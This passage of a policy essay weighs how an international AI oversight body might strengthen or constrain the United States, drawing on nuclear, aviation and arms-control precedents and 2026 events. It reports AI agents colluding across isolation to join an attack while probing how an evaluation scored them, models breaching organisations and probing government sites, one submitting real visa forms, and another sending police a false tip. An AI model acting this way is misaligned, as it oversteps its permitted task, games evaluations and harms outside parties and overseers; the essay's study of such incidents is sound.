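To close these gaps, the agreement would restrict research itself, because counting chips alone would only delay the AI development it is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Officials would interview some of them, monitor where they worked and place auditors in certain organisations. The American secrecy law of 1946 is a precedent, but IAEA inspectors have no comparable control over scientists.

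### A benefit that suppliers can withhold

Countries that bought American reactors needed American fuel for years afterwards. In AI, a supplier can withhold new chips or access to models on its servers, but open-weight models give buyers an alternative. The further those models lag behind the best ones, the weaker that alternative is.

Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a range of tests, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese company, reported 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other open-weight models in its comparison, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The best open-weight model therefore scored about a fifth below the leader. This gap does not convert precisely into months of progress. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States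 paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their estimate compares countries rather than open and closed models, and predates the models of 2026.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that if open-weight models are good enough for most business and military purposes, states will have less reason to collect controlled chips. Belfield replies that countries need advanced chips to run models on a large scale as well as to train them, so a government could download a model for free but still lack the hardware to offer it to millions of people.

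The gradual value of AI also helps suppliers more than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. A country can deter its enemies with one old bomb, but a country with an old AI model falls behind as its rivals improve theirs, so it has to keep buying chips or access. But a model that is a year behind may be all a government needs for surveillance or propaganda, and cutting off supplies will not take it away.

### State ownership

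In the 1940s the American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear industries. Private companies now develop most frontier AI models, and several scholars Hatz reviews count this among the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn note that these companies, unlike governments with nuclear weapons, profit by making their technology widely available.

Inspection does not require state ownership. The IAEA inspected privately owned plants in West Germany and Japan, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each American commercial power plant. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would leave large data centres in private hands, so it would depend on whether governments can compel companies to let inspectors in. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 suggests that Washington can compel AI companies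 to do a great deal when it wants to.

Government ownership can even make inspection harder. Other states may most want to check military data centres, but Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods there, which would somewhat reduce confidence in the agreement.

### A danger that the main powers agree on

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons could do, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 23 years. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping further spread. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

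In 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Belfield replied a year later that the key states already agreed, to a remarkable degree, that frontier AI could threaten national security. He accepted that scientists had not reached a consensus but expected tests of new models to provide the evidence.

The incidents of 2026 provided some evidence from outside planned tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July began during an evaluation of OpenAI's agents. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation scored them.

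The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

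Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reports. On 25 September, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Days later, Trump promised never to hold AI back, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

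The United States and China therefore seem to be developing a shared sense of danger about accidents. Both want to be told when an AI system gets out of control, perhaps because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. They have not agreed that anyone should build less powerful models or work more slowly. The UN committee that approved Frank Aiken's paragraph in 1958 had reached a similar point. Its recognition of the danger led to a treaty, but only after ten years and with both superpowers in favour.

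### Aviation as a rival model

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on organisations that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Its rules go back to a conference in Chicago in late 1944, where more than 50 countries discussed postwar air travel.

The United States, which had a large lead in aircraft production, wanted airlines to compete freely. Britain feared that American airlines would dominate and asked for an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The conference left landing rights and market access to deals between pairs of governments, and Britain and the United States made theirs in Bermuda in 1946.

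The delegates did agree on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences. The organisation, which began work in 1947, still updates them. The Soviet Union stayed away from Chicago and did not join until 1970, so the standards spread for more than two decades without one of the two superpowers.

A similar arrangement for AI could include common methods for testing models and reporting incidents, while governments handled chips and export controls separately. Aviation also separates accident investigations from decisions about legal liability, which encourages pilots and airlines to report mistakes. The same separation could encourage AI developers to report failures that may otherwise stay hidden.

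The comparison with aviation has weaknesses too. An airliner has to land, and the country where it lands can inspect it or turn it away, but an AI model can cross a border as a file. Aviation standards also mainly prevent accidents, which no government wants. They do not stop a state from acquiring aircraft, and Belfield points out that the aviation organisation has no non-proliferation regime behind it. Aviation is therefore a better guide to preventing the kind of accident that happened in 2026 than to keeping dangerous AI models away from hostile governments.

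The Chicago arrangement also appealed to the United States as the leading state, which gave up little by accepting common technical rules and could use its lead in aircraft to bargain over routes with one government at a time. It later used its lead in reactors to bargain in the same way.

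## How could an oversight body strengthen the leading state?

An oversight body could add to the leading state's authority in four ways. It could adopt rules that match what the state's companies already do, so that rivals have to adapt. It could offer access to models and chips in return for compliance. Its testing and reporting could give the state information it would otherwise lack. The state could also cite an international duty to justify firmer control over companies at home. However, in 2026 the United States restricted access, interfered with testing and demanded incident reports without any such body, so a body might add less authority than this list suggests.

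### Rules that suit the leader's companies

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states often agree that they need a common rule but disagree about which one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two states gains 10 from a common standard built on its own practices, 6 from one built on the other's, and 3 if they keep separate standards. Both do better with a common standard, but each gains 4 more if that standard is its own. If one state commits to its standard first and refuses to change it, the other gains 6 by accepting that standard and 3 by keeping its own. Krasner added that powerful states can decide who takes part, or change the payoffs with threats and rewards.

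In *Setting International Standards* (2003) and the book *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied who manages to move first in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards organisations agree on technical specifications. Companies that hear about a new standard early can shape the draft, while latecomers pay to redesign their products. European companies tended to do better than American ones, despite the size of the American economy. Each European country was represented by a single national organisation that fitted well into the international system, whereas hundreds of American organisations competed to write standards.

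The United States got its national standard for shipping containers accepted abroad, but the standard did not suit its leading container companies. As Marc Levinson recounts in *The Box* (2006), an American committee settled in 1961 on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, and ISO soon adopted them. European railways, which mostly used smaller containers, had to adapt or stay out of the new trade. But Sea-Land and Matson, the two American companies that had pioneered container shipping, used 35-foot and 24-foot containers, so they also faced the cost of changing.

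The United States is still working on its national standard for AI. A draft federal bill, the GAAIA, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits. The law firm Haug Partners writes that the bill would position the country as the global standard-setter for vetting AI models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October 2026 for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause. OpenAI evidently keeps detailed records already, since METR could count the messages its agents exchanged before the Hugging Face attack. If an oversight body adopted these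 practices, a foreign developer without such records would have more work to do to comply.

However, Krasner's argument is strongest where equipment must be compatible. A container that does not fit the crane is useless, so shipping lines had strong reasons to follow the common size. By contrast, a developer that ignores an American testing standard still has a working model. Its government will care about the standard only if breaking it means losing customers, chips or something else of value.

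### What a state would pay for access

Conditional access would supply that loss, and Altman's proposed forum relies on it. A state joins if:

value of access − cost of compliance > outside option

The burdens of compliance include inspections, slower releases and the political damage of letting foreigners write the rules. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose access to the best models and chips is worth 10 to a state, and the alternatives are worth 4. The leading state can then impose burdens of up to 6. If open-weight or rival models improve and raise the value of the alternatives to 8, the limit falls to 2.

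A state will also consider how long its access will last. Suppose it sees a one-in-five chance of being cut off, which would leave it with nothing for a while because it has built its systems around American models. Access is then worth only 8 on average.

| Invented example | Value of access | Outside option | Highest cost the leader can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alternatives, secure access | 10 | 4 | 6 |
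| Good alternatives, secure access | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor alternatives, one-in-five risk of a cut-off | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Good alternatives, one-in-five risk of a cut-off | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An oversight body could strengthen the leading state's position if other suppliers joined and refused to serve outsiders. States that stayed out would then have fewer alternative suppliers, much as nuclear buyers did after 1992. This would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The body could also limit when a supplier may cut off a member. Access would then be worth more to members, and the leading state could ask for more in return, but it would give up some of its freedom to cut them off.

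States also differ in how much they would concede for access. A state with strong developers of its own might have an outside option close to 10, so it would concede very little for access alone. A single set of rules for everyone would have to be mild enough for such states to accept, or they would not join.

### The June order to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Section three of the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company by other means.

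Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

The reason for the order remains disputed. Officials had learned of the way around the models' protections from another American company. This bypass could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said other models could do the same things. Some reporting pointed instead to fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this account came from a single source.

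Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown set out the two legal grounds for the directive in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

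Both provisions existed before 2026, but the lawyers consider this use of them new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power. The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, including allies.

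An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Anthropic, whose objection was narrower, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

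On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. Fortune (2026) reported that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, ending the 18-day shutdown, and that Lutnick said officials had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Meanwhile, another developer had agreed at the government's request to release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it gave to officials.

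The episode is strong evidence of the US government's authority over domestic companies, but much weaker evidence of its authority over other states. Anthropic complied within hours and then agreed to work on the government's standards, and a second developer limited its release without a public order. Foreign users lost access, but there is no sign that the US government told their governments what they could do to restore it. The conditions for access have to be published if access is to be conditional, and the US government had not published the letter when Hoefer wrote about it three days later.

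### Who gets to test first

Anyone who tests a model before its release learns what it can do and where its protections fail, and may also learn which software flaws it has found. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos preview identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. A government that learns of such flaws early can repair its own systems first. Its intelligence services could also exploit the flaws in countries that don't yet know about them.

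The United States already has several ways to get this information. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Under the June order, the National Security Agency draws up a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify for review. The government has also brought developers together with banks, hospitals and energy networks to share vulnerabilities AI systems find, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

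In September the administration tried to control an ally's access to new AI models by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give them to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard. The request became public while the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York promoting global principles for AI and a leading role for the institute.

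The report cites no legal basis for the request, and the June order could hardly provide one because it is voluntary. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders could not tell whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The companies still had reasons to comply. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, points out that developers who proceed without government approval know they could face legal and financial consequences. Commerce had shown in June how quickly such consequences could follow, and the Defense Department had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

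By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced the next day that the institute could test the latest models before release. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted by NDTV Profit.

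Britain got its access back by lobbying, and neither government has disclosed what, if anything, the United States received in return. Washington may simply have decided that it benefits from the institute's work. The institute is the best-funded public body of its kind, and its findings about American models are useful to American officials too.

An oversight body would benefit the United States mainly by providing information about foreign developers. American agencies can already download and test Chinese open-weight models, but they cannot demand to know what went wrong inside a Chinese laboratory. A body with reporting rules could ask, and American experts would be well placed to interpret the answers, much as American intelligence and training give the United States extra influence in the IAEA. However, the United States would have to answer the same questions.

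### International duties and domestic powers

A government can find it easier to regulate its companies when it has promised other states to do so. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The next year, Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty, which requires private companies to declare their work with certain chemicals and admit international inspectors. The American chemical industry supported joining, partly because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay outside. Foreign competitors in member states also had to accept the same duties, which addressed the common complaint that regulation puts domestic companies at a disadvantage. Congress kept some control by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

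The administration's demand for AI incident reports shows what happens without such a foundation. In early October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

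On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump had created five days earlier to coordinate AI policy, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, as quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The officials called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

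The legal basis is hard to identify. Eastland describes the demand as part of a broader effort to rely on existing liability law, which legal experts she cites doubt is strong enough. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later, its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was still treating mandatory reporting as something to consider, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He would have had little reason to consider creating a binding federal duty if one had already existed on 9 October.

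Other laws offer only partial support. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories in their shared definition require actual harm. The thresholds range from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it far from clear that even the Hugging Face breach qualified. In 2024 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. A House bill drafted in June 2026, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make certain developers report to the commerce secretary.

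By 12 November, officials were still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They had also softened their approach. At a meeting that day, according to a Bloomberg account in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, they urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents over the next 12 months, hoping that AI companies would report more. CNA mentions a similar plan for operators of critical infrastructure.

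This change may produce better reports than the October warning. Hoefer explains that a prosecutor or plaintiff can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Companies also can't report an incident until they notice it. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not discover it until late September, and the police heard in early October. A duty to report immediately could not have shortened the first two months of that delay.

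An international agreement could replace an uncertain demand with a shared definition, a deadline and a law to enforce them. It could use the definition of a "control incident" in the October practices, which applies when an agent takes significant actions without instructions and gets past the measures meant to limit its task or keep humans in charge, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. That would probably cover the visa applications. But Congress would still have to pass the law, and it could do so without waiting for other countries. A treaty would help mainly by reassuring reluctant members of Congress that foreign developers had to report too.

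### Leverage with and without a body

People who want a US-led body can point to the power that Washington used haphazardly in 2026. Washington made two leading models unavailable worldwide with one letter, and put an ally's access to unreleased models in doubt with only a request. With published rules, it could have used the same power to gain concessions, for example by offering foreign organisations access to Mythos 5 once their governments adopted common security tests. But the June order cut off American customers too, and it set no conditions that other governments could meet.

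Others will conclude that the United States has no use for an oversight body. When it used export controls in June, it acted within days, consulted nobody and changed its decision when it wished. An international organisation would have taken longer and might have refused. This argument is convincing when the aim is to keep an American model out of foreign hands. Export controls achieved that, and an oversight body could have added little except delay.

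The argument is weaker when the aim is to change what other states do. Neither the June order nor the September request obligated a Chinese developer to do anything, and the October demand was about companies the government could already reach. The United States needs other governments' agreement to get incident reports from foreign laboratories or to have common tests adopted abroad. Separate deals might achieve this, as they did with reactors in the 1950s. An oversight body would be more useful if many states had to follow the same rules, or if some would accept international testers but refuse American ones.

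The events of 2026 also made such agreement harder to secure. Britain, a close ally with a respected testing institute, still had to lobby for access it had previously enjoyed. Foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States lost access to their employer's models. A government deciding whether to build its public services on American AI would be unwise to ignore the risk of being cut off. In the invented example, a one-in-five risk reduced the highest acceptable cost from 6 to 4.

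If the United States could use the body to cut members off at will, they would be accepting inspections and reporting duties in return for access no more secure than before. To get much for its offer, Washington would have to accept limits on orders like the one it sent to Anthropic, such as requirements for advance notice, published reasons or a decision by several members.

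## How could an oversight body constrain the leading state?

Opponents of an oversight body expect it to limit far more than the United States' power to cut off access to its technology. McBride and Thierer (2025) write in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the United States would be foolish to "tie its own hands" with binding rules on AI. They argue that limits would let rivals catch up, that inspectors would need access to company secrets, that hostile states would use the negotiations for their own ends, and that some governments would cheat. American officials add that a forum for discussion can grow into a regulator.

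### What American officials reject

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center is supposed to evaluate American and foreign models, concentrating on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

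So the administration accepts that international standards will exist and wants Americans to write them. It objects to other governments or international bodies imposing rules on American companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it supported cooperation between like-minded countries but complained that too many international efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies (quoted in Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

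Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios (2025). In New Delhi five months later, Kratsios (2026) argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts were either symbolic or deprived countries of self-determination.

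He also warned that the world could leave AI's promise unrealised for decades, as it had with nuclear power. He did not blame the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy and is a poor example of international control stifling a technology. Construction costs, national licensing and public reaction to accidents did more to hold nuclear power back.

The State Department was more open to cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he said officials were still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to infrastructure and deepfakes. Later that month he urged partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

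President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch the technology through its own Justice Department (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He seemed to soften in a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026).

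That remark was about safeguards he might agree on with Democrats in Congress. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and added that the United States would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His position on domestic rules may be changing, but there is no sign that he has changed his position on an international regulator.

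The administration's main alternative is the voluntary accord with six American companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues for firmer domestic rules. It credits the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which put private nuclear companies under a single federal regulator, with helping the United States stay ahead.

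### Ceilings and speed limits

McBride and Thierer warn that if the United States limits its AI industry, other countries will catch up with it or overtake it. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument against hurried domestic regulation, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Whether they are right depends on how the industry is limited.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading state's AI capability is 100, the follower's is 80, and each gains 20 points a year. The follower is then one year behind, which is also where Trump placed China in the CBS interview, according to The Insider's Russian summary (2026).

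| Rule | Leader and follower after one year | After two years | The leader's lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 and 100 | 140 and 120 | Stays at one year |
| Common ceiling of 110 | 110 and 100 | 110 and 110 | Gone after 18 months |
| Both halve their pace | 110 and 90 | 120 and 100 | Doubles to two years |
| Only the leader halves its pace | 110 and 100 | 120 and 120 | Gone after two years |

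The common ceiling stops the leader after six months, while the follower can keep improving for another year. If both states instead halve their pace, the gap stays at 20 points, but the follower now needs two years to cover it. The leader still has to wait an extra year for whatever a model at 120 could do.

The training limits that Scher and colleagues propose would set a ceiling. Amodei's proposed limits on pace would be closer to both states halving their speed, but only if China adopted them too. A treaty can also set a different ceiling for each country. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, and Japan to 315,000. This protected the two leading navies until Japan, which resented its lower limit, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favored the leading states even more, since the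 nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals.

The illustration leaves out copying, which could lengthen or shorten the time the follower needs to catch up. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from imitating the leader. When the leader halves its pace, there is less to imitate, so the follower gains 15 points a year instead of 20 and needs four years to catch up instead of two. But if the follower steals the leader's best model, it closes the gap at once under any of these rules.

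It also assumes that somebody can measure capability exactly. If tests of AI models were wrong by 5 points either way, one state could reach 115 under the ceiling while another had to stop at 105. That 10-point gap is half the leader's original advantage.

McBride and Thierer dispute the assumption that both states would obey. If the follower ignores a shared speed limit, only the leader slows down. Trump makes a similar point when he says that China sets itself no limits. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, question a different assumption, that the leader would keep its advantage without any rules. They argue that export controls have only delayed China and that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If they are right, the United States would give up less by accepting limits than the table suggests, and could bargain better now than after its lead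 has shrunk. Trump's estimate of a year does not settle whether they are right, because it is a politician's remark rather than a measurement and does not show whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told them to "go ahead" and stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. That advice would work for a company frightened by its own model. But if every leading American developer followed it and Chinese developers did not, the United States would slow down alone, which is the outcome Johnson fears.

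### Accidents, theft and sabotage

Leading in AI also exposes a country to risk. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American laboratory, probed American government websites, and the most capable models are the most worth stealing. A common security standard would therefore protect the leading state more than its rivals. Washington could impose such a standard on its own companies without an oversight body, but not on foreign laboratories.

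Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how national sovereignty would protect the United States from dangers that cross borders, such as a pandemic caused by a pathogen designed abroad with AI. It adds that a race gives the second-place country a reason to cripple the leader's projects, possibly by force. Brundage and Werner fear that if China's leaders thought American AI threatened their rule, they might cut corners on safety or speed up plans to invade Taiwan.

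The administration gives these dangers less weight. Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. McBride and Thierer similarly wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats. The accidents of 2026 make it harder to treat loss of control as purely speculative, though they don't refute McBride and Thierer's claim about weapons. They also don't show that an international body would have prevented the accidents, since the companies involved had not contained their own agents.

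### Inspections and secrets

McBride and Thierer think checking compliance would require deep access to models, training data and proprietary code. They doubt states would grant this access, because the information is so valuable to competitors. They note that companies refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes. Developers have since let American and British institutes test their models, but admitting inspectors from a body that includes China would be a much larger concession.

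The usual solution in arms control is "managed access", which lets inspectors answer a particular question while the host hides everything else. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out rules for this when one member demands an inspection of another. The host can remove confidential papers, cover equipment and switch off computer screens. It can ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of entering them all, and it can restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty. The IAEA's Additional Protocol has similar rules for protecting commercial secrets, and IAEA agreements let a state refuse individual inspectors.

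Inspectors at a data centre could check some limits on training without seeing a model's weights. They could not tell from these checks whether the model was safe to release, so a body that enforced safety standards would need more access than a body that enforced a limit on computing power. The safety body would also collect confidential information from many developers in one place, which would attract spies.

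Managed access has another drawback for the leading state. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it insisted that no samples taken in the United States be sent to foreign laboratories. Other countries could demand the same exception, which would make it harder for Washington to trust inspections abroad. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the most intrusive part of the system went untested.

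### Rivals with a vote

An oversight body would have to define what counts as "safe", and McBride and Thierer ask who would decide. They fear that other governments could press the United States to accept limits on AI systems' output, which would conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They also expect authoritarian states to use the body to promote their own norms, and say Russia and China have done this with the internet.

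American courts would offer some protection. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution's limits. But a majority of the oversight body's members could still adopt a rule that the United States would then have to reject, with some diplomatic damage.

An oversight body could weight its members' votes. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial crisis, votes depend largely on each member's financial contribution. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block those decisions alone. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, requires a double majority when it holds a formal vote: 60 per cent of the members must support a proposal,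 and those supporters must provide 60 per cent of the money. Neither the donors nor the more numerous recipients can impose a decision on the other group.

An AI body could weight votes by computing power or the number of frontier developers instead of by money. This would protect the United States from being outvoted, but it would give weaker states less reason to join. A formula based on current computing power would also shift votes to China if China caught up.

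If the leading state refused to take part, its rivals could still write rules. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). American companies may have to follow rules the United States never accepted when they operate in countries that did accept them, even though the United States itself does not have to follow them.

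### Cheating and withdrawal

McBride and Thierer write that countries break their commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. Biological weapons provide the best evidence for this. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could cheat for years.

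Safety agreements may sometimes bind authoritarian states, despite the claim that they never will. Brundage and Werner point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several useful arms control agreements while competing fiercely. They recommend that the United States and China first find ways to check each other's use of computing power. Their model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Such a trial can show whether a method works before either side depends on it.

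How quickly inspectors detect cheating matters as much as whether they detect it. Suppose both states in the illustration agree to gain only 10 points a year, but the follower secretly continues at 20. The gap shrinks by 10 points a year. If inspectors discover this after six months, the leader is still 15 points ahead. If the leader must then give three months' notice before leaving, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its advantage falls to 12.5 points. When it returns to its old pace, its lead is seven and a half months instead of a year. If nobody notices the cheating, the lead disappears after two years.

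A withdrawal clause therefore limits the damage only if the government is willing to use it quickly. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking a treaty banning land-based medium-range missiles, but did not withdraw until 2019. It spent part of that time trying to bring Russia back into compliance and keep its own allies united, and it might do the same with an AI agreement.

Suspending part of an agreement may be easier than leaving it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a member build more warships than its quota if construction by an outside power threatened its security. An AI agreement could similarly relax its limit for the other members while one state was in breach. This would protect compliant members, but a government that wanted to escape the limit could use a doubtful accusation as an excuse.

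### Expanding mandates

*US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (News, 2026) reports that Kratsios warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue could not be allowed to "drift towards global governance". He had earlier complained in New Delhi that concerns such as climate and equity become excuses for bureaucratic control. An AI safety body might begin with cyberattacks and later take up bias, employment or data centre energy use.

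International organisations do expand. The Financial Action Task Force, which Brookings recommends as a model, added the financing of terrorism to its work on money laundering in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Its mandate originally had an end date, but governments kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2019, so an expiry date alone is a weak safeguard.

The task force's expansion also suited the United States, which after the attacks of September 2001 wanted other countries to stop terrorists from moving money. The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA new powers that the United States wanted, but only in states that accept it. A leading state that fears new tasks could insist on a similar right to opt out, or on unanimous approval for each one. Unanimity would let the United States block an investigation into American data centres' energy use, and would let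 China block a new duty to report accidents in Chinese laboratories.

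## Would an oversight body strengthen or constrain the leading companies?

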